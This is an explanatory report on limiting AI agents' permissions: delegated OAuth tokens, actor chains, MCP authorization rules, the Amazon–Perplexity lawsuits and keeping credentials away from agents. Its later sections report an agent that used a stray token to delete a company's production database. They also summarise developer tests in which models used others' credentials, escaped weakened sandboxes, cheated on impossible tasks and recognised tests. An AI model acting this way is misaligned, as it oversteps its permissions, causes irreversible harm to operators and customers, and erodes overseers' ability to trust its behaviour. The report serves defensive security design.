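Michael Scott, head of information security at the data-access company Immuta, takes the opposite position in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities" that don't receive all their users' permissions. An agent may do a task in a way that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, or connect pieces of information that a person would overlook. It may also work for several employees with different rights. Immuta reviews each agent an employee builds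 before it can be published.

Scott offers experience rather than data, and his company sells products in this area. But the simulations described earlier, in which agents often chose more powerful tools than they needed, support part of his case. So does the speed of agents, because an agent that is as careful as its user can still be a greater risk with the same permissions. Suppose an engineer makes 50 changes to systems in a working day, and her agent makes its usual 1,200 calls in an hour. At the same rate of mistakes per action, the agent would make 24 times as many mistakes in that hour as she makes all day. The gap in harmful mistakes would be smaller, because many of the agent's calls only read something.

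The two positions are compatible. Ibrahim and Li agree with Scott that agents should have their own identities and shouldn't impersonate users. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, the employee's rights are an upper limit, and the agent gets only the rights that her delegation and its current session allow. Scott objects to an agent that automatically receives all of its user's rights. Using the existing rules for $U$ and a separate, lower ceiling for $A$ could satisfy both.

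They do disagree about how much work should go into $A$. If the employee rules are accurate, a company may need only a short ceiling that excludes a few dangerous actions. But those rules are often poor, as the unused permissions in the previous section suggest, and an assistant that reuses them also gets access to every folder that someone shared by mistake. Reuse is therefore a good choice for document systems whose owners keep the access lists accurate. A separate ceiling is worth the effort for production systems, where roles have grown over years and a mistake can take a service down.

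Scott also suggests that anyone buying a product to manage agents' identities ask what happens when an authorised agent requests data that its task doesn't need. A system that has only $U$ and $A$ will hand over the data and perhaps report it later. To block the request, the system also needs some version of $T$.

Some agents run without a user. An agent that responds to alerts overnight, for example, has no requester whose permissions it can borrow. Such an agent is better given its own identity, with a named owner and a separate task list for each type of alert, so that it works with $A \cap T$ rather than all of $A$. Ibrahim and Li would instead have every agent act only under a user's delegation. This agent would then need a standing delegation from its owner, which would end when the owner left the company.

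Using the user's session is still defensible when $U$ is small, as with a test account that holds no real data. It may also be the only option, because many outside websites offer customers only a login.

### When an outside service owns the account

Inside a company, the organisation that sets the agent's permissions also owns the systems. On a shopping site, the customer can let an agent use her account, but the site's owner may not want the agent there.

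In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon in the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after the launch that the assistant wasn't welcome. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if the browser had announced that an agent was active, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against computer hacking, and a similar California law.

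On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She saw strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision. Under that decision, according to a summary on Mondaq, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials with that third party.

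The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents that act for users on online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company, and that the assistant is a tool. The customer's browser contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, so the customer accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. In the earlier Facebook decision, the court had dealt mainly with authorization and had assumed, without discussion, that the outside company had gained access.

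Smith was also concerned that if using the assistant counted as hacking, customers who asked it to buy something could face criminal charges for helping. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and they do the same in civil cases under this law.

The ruling covers only Comet's assistant on the evidence so far and creates no general law for agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a company could control its agent in a way that means the company itself gains access. The second question matters for agents that browse from their maker's cloud, like the one the MacStories reviewer used, because the maker's computer contacts the site. Those agents might be closer to the Facebook case, but the ruling doesn't decide this.

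The customer's consent therefore helped Perplexity against a charge of hacking, but it didn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Amazon did so in September, when it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

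In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December she had cut parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

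The dispute also shows why agents often impersonate their users on outside sites. An agent that identifies itself lets the site set rules for it, but is also easy to block. As long as sites block agents that identify themselves, the makers of agents have a reason to hide what their agents are. Amazon's position that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's refusal is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if Amazon weren't also offering its own AI agents.

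The August ruling offers limited reassurance to a company whose agent uses an employee's login at a supplier's site. If the employee is the one accessing the site, she or her employer may also be the one breaking its terms, and the supplier can close the account. Before connecting the agent, the company should read those terms and ask whether the supplier offers a separate route for automated access. In effect, an outside service adds another set to the formula, which contains whatever the service allows agents to do in a customer's account and was empty for Muse on Amazon in September 2026.

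## Passing part of a user's authority to an agent and its sub-agents

Delegation limits the engineer's agent to 6 permissions only if the deployment service can identify the user, the acting agent and what the task needs. An access token can carry this information. A standard procedure called token exchange produces such a token, and repeating it gives a sub-agent some of the agent's permissions.

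### A token exchange, step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the exchange as a request to an authorization server. In the running example, it works like this:

1. The agent starts with two tokens. One represents the engineer, who has logged in, and the other represents the agent itself.
2. It sends both to the authorization server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". The request also includes the service where the agent wants to use the new token and the scope it wants.
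3. The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for this engineer. Her token can settle the second question with a field called "may_act", which identifies who is allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token. If it grants a different scope from the one requested, its reply has to include the scope it granted.
5. The agent presents the new token to the deployment service.

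Decoded, the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "engineer",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud": "deployment-service",
  "scope": "logs:read config:read config:write
            builds:start builds:read staging:restart",
  "exp": 1791368100
}
```

The token also has a signature, so nobody can edit a field without the service noticing.

| Field | What it contains | What the deployment service has to check |
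|---|---|---|
| iss | The server that issued the token | It trusts this issuer and the signature is genuine |
| sub | The user whose authority the agent is using | Her role includes the requested action |
| act | The agent that is acting | The agent's ceiling includes the action |
| aud | The audience, meaning the service the token is for | The audience is the deployment service itself |
| scope | The actions the token allows, here six | The requested action is one of them |
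| exp | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | That time hasn't passed |

The sub, act and scope fields supply the three sets in the overlap formula. If a service reads only sub, the agent again impersonates the engineer with all 120 of her permissions, and an administrator can't block the agent there without also blocking her. Services written before agents existed may well behave this way, because they look up the user and ignore fields they don't recognise.

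The authorization server could apply the ceiling itself when it issues the token, which helps with services that can't read the act field. But if an administrator then removed a permission from the ceiling, tokens already issued would keep that permission until they expired.

A company can follow the standard and still end up with impersonation. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without it produces a token that identifies only the user. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token identifies both the user and the agent. The company can check by decoding an issued token and looking for the act field.

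The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid. If the engineer's own token works at the deployment service, the agent now has one token for 6 permissions and another for 120. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the user's token has the authorization server as its audience, so the agent can exchange it there, but any other service that checks the audience will refuse it. The authorization server should also make the agent prove its identity before each exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals the engineer's token can exchange it for others.

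### Earlier actors in a chain

Suppose the agent starts a sub-agent to read the logs. The sub-agent gets its token through a second exchange, and the authorization server can record both actors by placing one act field inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "log-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Under the standard, a service may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, while earlier actors are "informational only". If the company bans the coding agent, a service that follows this rule still has to accept the token of the log reader that the coding agent started. The authorization server can refuse further exchanges, but this doesn't affect tokens it has already issued.

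The earlier names warrant caution. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a proposal for adding signed evidence of each step, points out that a service reading the chain relies on the token's issuer to have preserved it faithfully. That trust is reasonable inside one company, where the same authorization server issued every token, but harder to justify when the last issuer belongs to another organisation. South wants the final service to be able to verify the whole path back to the user cryptographically, which the nested fields alone don't allow.

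### Why coarse scopes undo the benefit

The sample token has six narrow scopes, but many services offer less choice. Suppose the deployment service has a single scope, "deploy", which covers 40 of the engineer's permissions, including all 25 that her role shares with the agent's ceiling. The agent can ask only for "deploy", so it gets 25 permissions, the same as if nobody had specified a task. If the service also ignored the act field, it would allow all 40.

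A blog post from tianpan.co (2026) describes a server where one token covers all twenty tools, like the broad GitHub token mentioned earlier.

Even narrow scopes can together grant too much access, because a token requested for several scopes and several services allows every scope at every service. Suppose the company runs staging and production as separate services, and the agent needs to compare their logs before it restarts staging. It requests two scopes, reading logs and restarting, at both services. The token gives it $2 \times 2 = 4$ permissions, including permission to restart production, when it needs only 3.

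A request that pairs each action with its resource avoids this. It would list reading staging logs, reading production logs and restarting staging, and the agent would get only those permissions. An administrator can also judge "restart staging" much more easily than "deploy". However, someone has to define these actions for every service, and the agent has to know which ones to request. If a service supports only scopes, the agent can get the same result with two tokens, one for reading logs at both services and one for restarting staging.

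### Narrowing authority along the chain

A sub-agent should never receive more than the agent that started it has. If $P_i$ is the set of permissions at step $i$ and $R_{i+1}$ is what the next holder requests, the rule is

$$P_{i+1} = P_i \cap R_{i+1}.$$

South calls this scope attenuation. In the running example, the log reader requests permissions to read logs, the configuration and performance figures. The coding agent lacks the last of these, so the log reader receives only the first two.

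| Holder | Permissions requested | Received with specific scopes | Received with only "deploy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None, they come with her role | 120 | 120 |
| Coding agent | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| Log reader | 3 | 2 | 25 |

The last column assumes that both agents have the same ceiling. If only one scope is available, the second exchange can't narrow the sub-agent's access, so a sub-agent whose job is to read logs can also restart services.

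The engineer's role does include reading performance figures. If the authorization server checked the log reader's request against her role instead of the coding agent's token, it would grant all three permissions, and the sub-agent could do something its parent couldn't. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes to limit abuse, but their standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Anyone setting up such a server should test for this by having a sub-agent request a permission that the user has and the parent agent lacks.

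Another approach is to use tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the authorization server. Macaroons are one example, and they rely on a keyed hash, a function $H$ that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and creates a token with an identifier and a tag, $t_0 = H(K, \text{id})$. Anyone who adds a restriction $r$ replaces the tag with a new one computed from the old:

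$$t_1 = H(t_0, r_1), \qquad t_2 = H(t_1, r_2).$$

Suppose $r_1$ limits the coding agent to its 6 permissions. Before it starts the log reader, the agent adds $r_2$, "only reading logs and configuration", and gives the log reader the identifier, both restrictions and $t_2$. The deployment service has $K$, so it can recompute the tags, compare the last one with $t_2$ and then enforce both restrictions. If the log reader deletes $r_2$, it needs $t_1$ for a valid token, but it can't compute $t_1$ from $t_2$. It can still add a third restriction and pass on the narrower token.

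This protects only against a log reader that doesn't have $t_1$. The coding agent still has the wider token, and a sub-agent running under the same account on the same laptop may be able to read it.

South recommends token exchange where one organisation manages the agents centrally, and Macaroons or a similar token format, Biscuits, for looser networks. Exchange adds a delay because the agent has to contact the authorization server, but it keeps decisions in one place and makes access easier to withdraw. When an agent passes on a narrowed copy of a Macaroon or Biscuit, the issuer may not know who has it. Exchange seems the better choice for the engineer's company. Her agent makes 20 calls a minute, so one extra request each time it starts a sub-agent would hardly be noticeable.

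Neither method prevents the instruction from being misunderstood. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from management theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that a small misunderstanding can spread quickly down a long chain because each agent passes the request along as long as it breaks no clear rule. For example, the engineer might ask her agent to clear up the failed deployment, and a sub-agent with permission to change the configuration might receive this as an order to reset it. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. Their argument is based on human organisations, not an experiment, but it identifies a real limit of narrowing, since a sub-agent with two permissions can still misuse both.

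### Why a tool server may not pass a token on

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to other software. The agent's program is the client and sends requests to MCP servers, each of which offers a set of tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The protocol is clearly popular, though this figure doesn't count users, because automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly.

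An MCP server often gives agents access to another service. Suppose the engineer's agent uses one to work with the company's code repository. The agent sends the MCP server a token, and the server must then make its own request to the repository. The easiest way would be to forward the same token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), in the protocol's current version dated 28 July 2026, requires each server to reject tokens issued for another service and prohibits it from passing on the token it received from the client. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

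Forwarding works only if the repository does not check a token's audience and so accepts one issued for the MCP server. If several services do this, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens it receives at the others. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that the repository's log may show the wrong source for a request. The repository might trust a forwarded token on the assumption that the MCP server has checked it, when it has not. Forwarding can also let clients get around controls such as rate limits.

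The client must also name the intended server in a "resource" field whenever it requests a token, but this only offers protection if the authorization server supports the field and the MCP server checks the resulting token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says without giving figures that developers still widely omit both the field and the check, although the field has been mandatory since June 2025.

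The ban doesn't determine whose permissions the MCP server uses at the repository. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves this to whoever builds the server, and that the project's issue list has an open request for explicit token exchange support. Token exchange would suit this case well, since the main example from Jones and colleagues is a service that trades the token it received for one it can use at a second service. But a developer in a hurry can give the MCP server a shared service account for the repository. This complies with the ban on forwarding but brings back the confused deputy problem, because the repository can no longer identify the engineer as the source of the request.

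MCP's scope rules are also only partly reassuring. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and a refusal should list all the missing ones together, so an engineer whose agent gets stuck would know what to ask for. If the server gives no such guidance at the start, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. This list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a server publishes all its scopes, clients will request them all.

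When a client needs more access later, it should request the new scopes together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The token can therefore accumulate permissions during the day. If the engineer's agent needs 6 permissions for its first task, 5 different ones for its second and 4 more for its third, it finishes the day with 15, although the last task needed only 4. Starting a new authorization for each task would prevent this, but the engineer would have more requests to approve.

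MCP servers also don't have to support authorization at all, and these rules apply only if they do. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the agent directly should take their credentials from the environment instead. On the engineer's laptop, those credentials come from the environment variables that her agent already inherits.

### Where OAuth falls short

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, published South's paper in October 2025. According to the paper, OAuth works well when the user is present and the agent stays within one trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same authority to identify users. A typical case is a company assistant that looks up a customer and updates a project plan. One login system identifies both the employee and the agent, and one IT department sets the scopes. The paper doesn't test this by experiment,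 but its examples show where OAuth no longer works well.

The first is an agent that gathers a person's financial data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. Each has its own authorization server, and none can confirm the identity of both the user and the agent to all three. The engineer's agent has the same problem with her hosting provider, because the provider has no reason to accept a token from her company's login system. This is probably one reason people create long-lived tokens like the one on her disk. The paper describes a draft method in which the second organisation's authorization server accepts a token from the first and issues its own, which still identifies the original user and client. The two organisations must first agree to trust each other.

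When an agent works asynchronously, continuing after the user has left, the user's access token may expire before the task is finished. Setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits can take weeks, but a token tied to a manager's login session may last an hour. The paper proposes giving the agent a lasting identity of its own, linked to the user, so that it can log in separately. The paper acknowledges that such an identity is also a more valuable target, because an attacker could use it for weeks.

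The token format doesn't suit agents that serve several people, because its sub field identifies only one user. The paper found no widely used protocol that could limit an agent in a shared channel to what every member is allowed to read.

### What has changed since October 2025

One of South's complaints in the paper was that MCP let any program register itself as a client without a link to an accountable person or company. An act field isn't much use if nobody knows who is behind the name in it. MCP's July 2026 version discourages this kind of registration, keeping it only for older systems, and recommends that each client publish a description of itself at a web address it controls.

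According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must now also check which authorization server sent a reply, whenever the reply identifies it. They must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. These rules make it harder for an attacker who runs one server to collect codes or tokens meant for a different one. Descope, another login vendor, reports that Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company control its employees' connections centrally, appeared in an official version for the first time. Anthropic began adding support for the new version across its Claude products the day it came out.

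These changes make a single connection between an agent and a server safer, but they do less for long chains of agents. Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards, address such chains. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the exchange standard permits nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving and checking them from one exchange to the next. They propose six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain a token reveals and whether anyone can verify it. The choice of rules matters to a company that wants a traceable chain but doesn't want to show outsiders every agent it uses.

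*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) has the more modest aim of standardizing how the act field is written across different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Receipts* is an optional addition for services that need signed proof of the earlier steps. All three are proposals that could change or lapse, so a company buying a product now can't assume that two vendors' chains will be compatible. The McGuinness draft, for example, was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed.

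The older parts are enough for the engineer's company to start with. Its deployment service and login system are in the same trust domain, so one exchange per agent would produce tokens that identify both parties. The hosting provider is harder to cover because the company can't add token exchange to someone else's service.

### What the research proposals guarantee and assume

Researchers have gone further than the standards. Zhou and Zhang survey proposals that include AIP, CAPMAS, MiniScope, SUDP, VERA and a scheme by El Helou and colleagues. Ibrahim and Li propose recording delegations in a central graph instead of fixed tokens, because a token's contents can't be updated when circumstances change. Their system checks the delegation at every request, along with conditions such as "only inside the company network".

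| Proposal | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| El Helou and colleagues | A token contains only the scopes that best match the task description | The match is correct |
| CAPMAS | A sub-agent can't widen the Macaroon it receives | The scope was right at the start |
| AIP | Signed credentials tie authority to particular calls | Services verify the credentials |
| MiniScope | The agent never handles a reusable credential | Every request goes through the intermediary that has the credentials |
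| SUDP | A custodian carries out only the operation the user approved | The description she approved matches what the operation does |
| VERA | Withdrawing one delegation doesn't cut off a shared agent that has another valid one | The record of delegations is up to date |
| Ibrahim and Li | Each decision uses the current state of the delegation | Services can reach the central graph, and the company's existing rules are accurate |

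MiniScope and SUDP would help most with the engineer's hosting token because they keep it away from the agent and don't require the provider to support a new standard. They fail if the agent can find another copy on the disk.

CAPMAS and the method of El Helou and colleagues both select a scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, a comparison that may depend on a language model. This saves people from writing a permission list for every request. But Zhou and Zhang treat choosing a scope and enforcing it as separate guarantees. Cryptography can stop a later holder from widening a scope, while the choice of the original scope may rest on a model's judgement. If the model gives the coding agent 60 permissions for a repair that needs 6, a Macaroon will stop the sub-agents from exceeding those 60 but won't remove the 54 that the repair doesn't need.

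If the task description includes text from a web page or a customer's email, whoever wrote that text can also try to influence which permissions the model selects. Conseca, another system in the survey, derives its rules only from context that someone has designated as trusted. For the engineer's agent, the trusted context could be her request and the company's list of services, but not the log files or web pages the agent reads later.

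A fixed ceiling limits the damage from a bad choice. The model can propose any scope, but the authorization server removes everything outside $U \cap A$. In the running example, the worst proposal would give the agent 25 permissions instead of 120. The task needs only 6 of those 25, so a bad proposal can still be harmful if one of the other 19 is dangerous. Administrators should therefore choose the ceiling as if the agent will sometimes get all of it.

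## Stopping an agent from using credentials it was not given

Giving the engineer's agent a narrow delegated token does not stop it from reading and using the hosting token in her home directory, as any other program she runs can. In April 2026, a real company temporarily lost its production database because of a similar token.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

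On Friday 24 April, an agent in the coding program Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's flagship model at the time. According to Crane, it then did the following:

1. It ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that holds a service's data.
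3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domain names.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API (the interface programs use to send it requests) didn't require confirmation. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest usable backup PocketOS had left was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

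Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did recover it, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed this. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who never set up backups. The agent had used an older part of the API that also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable. Early accounts leave out the recovery, and both heise online's *AI agent deletes data* and the article in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describe PocketOS as working from the three-month-old backup.

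Railway then changed its API to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, as its website already did. Deletions through the API had taken effect immediately. Railway now also delays deleting the backups. If this rule had been in place in April, PocketOS would probably have had a short interruption instead of a lost weekend. But an agent with the same token can still request the deletion, and the 48 hours would run out if it did so on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday. The rule also covers only deletions, and nobody can undo an agent reading a password and sending it somewhere.

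### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root" (root is the Unix account that can do anything). Abdelwahab disagreed, saying that "the right scope existed" and that this token had the broadest one, access to the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear.

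Railway's documentation partly supports each of them. A January 2026 version of its *Public API Reference* describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project, so Crane was wrong about environments. But the tokens that customers could create at that time differed only in where they worked. None was limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domain names, and the same is true of the tokens that customers can create directly, as described in the November 2026 version, *Public API*.

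This matters because a project token might not have saved the database. 0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a user's report from September 2026, says project tokens can create and delete volumes. If that was also true in April, the outcome would have depended on which environment the token was for:

| Token in the file | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|
| Account token | Yes |
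| Workspace token | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | Yes |
| Project token for staging | No |
| Token for domain names only | No, but Railway didn't offer one |

Custom domain names usually belong to the production service, which is what customers visit. If PocketOS's domains did, the narrowest token that could manage them was the project token for production, which could also have deleted the volume. Crane was mostly right on the point that mattered most here.

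The request is consistent with Railway's statement that the token was broad, because it used the header for account and workspace tokens, not the one for project tokens. Since account and workspace tokens share a header, outsiders must rely on Railway's statement that this one covered the whole account.

Other hosts do limit tokens by operation. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists scopes that each allow one action on one type of resource. It also describes a full-access option that covers new functions as the company adds them, so a full-access token's permissions can grow after its owner has forgotten about it.

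Railway users had asked for something similar. One of them, mariocodesforfun, asked for read-only access in a forum thread and was told that a token has the same access as the user who creates it. A customer can therefore invite a second user with a restricted role and create the agent's token from that account. This is clumsy, but it works on any service that has roles and lets tokens inherit them.

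### What only the agent's explanation supports

Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. There is less evidence for why it did so. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

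A language model explains an earlier action by writing new text based on the conversation so far, so what Crane calls a confession may be a plausible story rather than a record of what led to the action. A log of the agent's steps could show whether it opened the documentation before it sent the request. It is harder to confirm that the agent guessed about staging or that it was trying to fix the mismatch. The case for better limits holds either way, because the token would have allowed the deletion whatever the agent's reason.

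### Why limiting one credential leaves the others untouched

Railway's server received a valid token with permission to delete the volume. It could not detect that the task concerned staging or that PocketOS had meant the token for domain names. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from a deployment script.

In the running example, delegation narrows only the delegated token, and any other credential the agent can reach still adds its permissions. Suppose the company gives the agent a delegated token with 6 permissions and keeps the engineer's login out of its reach, but forgets to do the same with the hosting token. With that token and the database password it leads to, the agent has $6 + 40 + 10 = 56$ permissions. If the company cut the delegated token to a single permission, the agent couldn't do the repair but would still have 51 permissions.

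### How often models use credentials they find

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own use of Claude Opus 4.6 before the PocketOS incident. The model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model, came out in February 2026. It describes an employee who asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where the model wasn't logged in. The model searched an internal system, found a token that it was aware belonged to someone else, and used it without asking the employee to log in. Another time, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from the user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

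These anecdotes show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. Anthropic also used another model to check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during ordinary work by Anthropic staff. The company reported "occasional" incidents of this kind, as well as cases where Opus 4.6 switched to overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed, but gave no count.

Anthropic also tested for this behaviour by giving models computer tasks that it had made impossible to complete as intended, while leaving an obviously unwanted shortcut available, such as credentials that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take such shortcuts, but it more often worked around the obstacle in other ways without asking, for example by creating a missing code repository itself.

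In another set of tests, with more than a hundred coding scenarios, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about risky actions, including deleting data volumes. Two months later, an agent running Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's volume. The test result may well have been correct, since a model can be more cautious on average and still make this mistake once.

Newer models do much better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from everything else). Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

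| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Most of these scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. The count also includes files, so the rate for credentials alone may be lower still. The result for Mythos 5.2 probably applies to the more widely available Fable 5.2 as well, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it was given.

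Models increasingly recognise tests, which is one reason for caution. Anthropic says this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate set of simulated conversations, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The increase of 8 percentage points seems too small to explain a fall from 21% to 3.1%, but the figures come from different tests, and models may recognise a weakened sandbox as a test more easily than a simulated conversation.

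Even a low rate can lead to repeated incidents when agents do many tasks. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a month, and in 1 task out of 50, or 200 in total, the agent gets stuck on something that a stray credential would solve. At 3.1%, agents would use a credential nobody gave them about 6 times a month, and at Mythos 5's rate about 78 times. The number of blocked tasks is invented, and the real rate may be well below 3.1%. But a company with stray tokens as powerful as the one at PocketOS wouldn't want this to happen even once. The rates also cover only Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence about agents built on other developers' models.

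### Why a written instruction is not an access control

A separate system enforces an access control and refuses forbidden requests regardless of what the agent has concluded. An instruction is text the model reads before it acts. It makes some actions less likely, but if the model still sends a request the instruction forbids, the server processes it as usual.

PocketOS had written instructions. In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. Crane says this matches both Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover the deletion, because a request to a hosting provider isn't a git command. Rule writers have to anticipate what the agent might do, and an agent's permissions are hard to list in advance for the same reason.

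A rule such as "use only the credentials you were given" is broader, but the model still has to interpret it. Somebody may have left a token in a project folder for the agent to use, or may have forgotten it there, and the agent often can't tell which from the file.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 suggest that instructions can reduce misbehavior but not reliably prevent it. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when the prompt told it not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks instead. On impossible computer tasks, it kept finding unapproved workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them, which earlier models had not done. Neither test specifically measured the use of found credentials, but an instruction takes only a minute to write, and the drop in cheating is large enough to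 make it worth including. The most useful version probably tells the agent what to do when it gets stuck, such as stopping and reporting a failed login. The company should still choose its access limits as if the instruction weren't there.

### Four ways to keep credentials away from an agent

The simplest remedy is to remove secrets from the disk so that an agent can't read them there. The main drawback is that people have to log in more often or fetch keys from a password manager. Finding every copy is also difficult, since a key deleted from a project's current files may survive in its version history. Revoking the old token at the service that issued it is therefore safer than just deleting the file. An agent running under the engineer's account may also be able to open her password manager while it is unlocked.

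Moving secrets to a central store also creates a more valuable target. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway that October in which an intruder obtained and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings where hosted services commonly keep passwords and keys. The attack affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Far fewer people are exposed when a laptop holds only a few tokens. For a company worried about its own agents, a central store is still better than a laptop where the agent can read everything, but the store should give each program only the secrets it needs.

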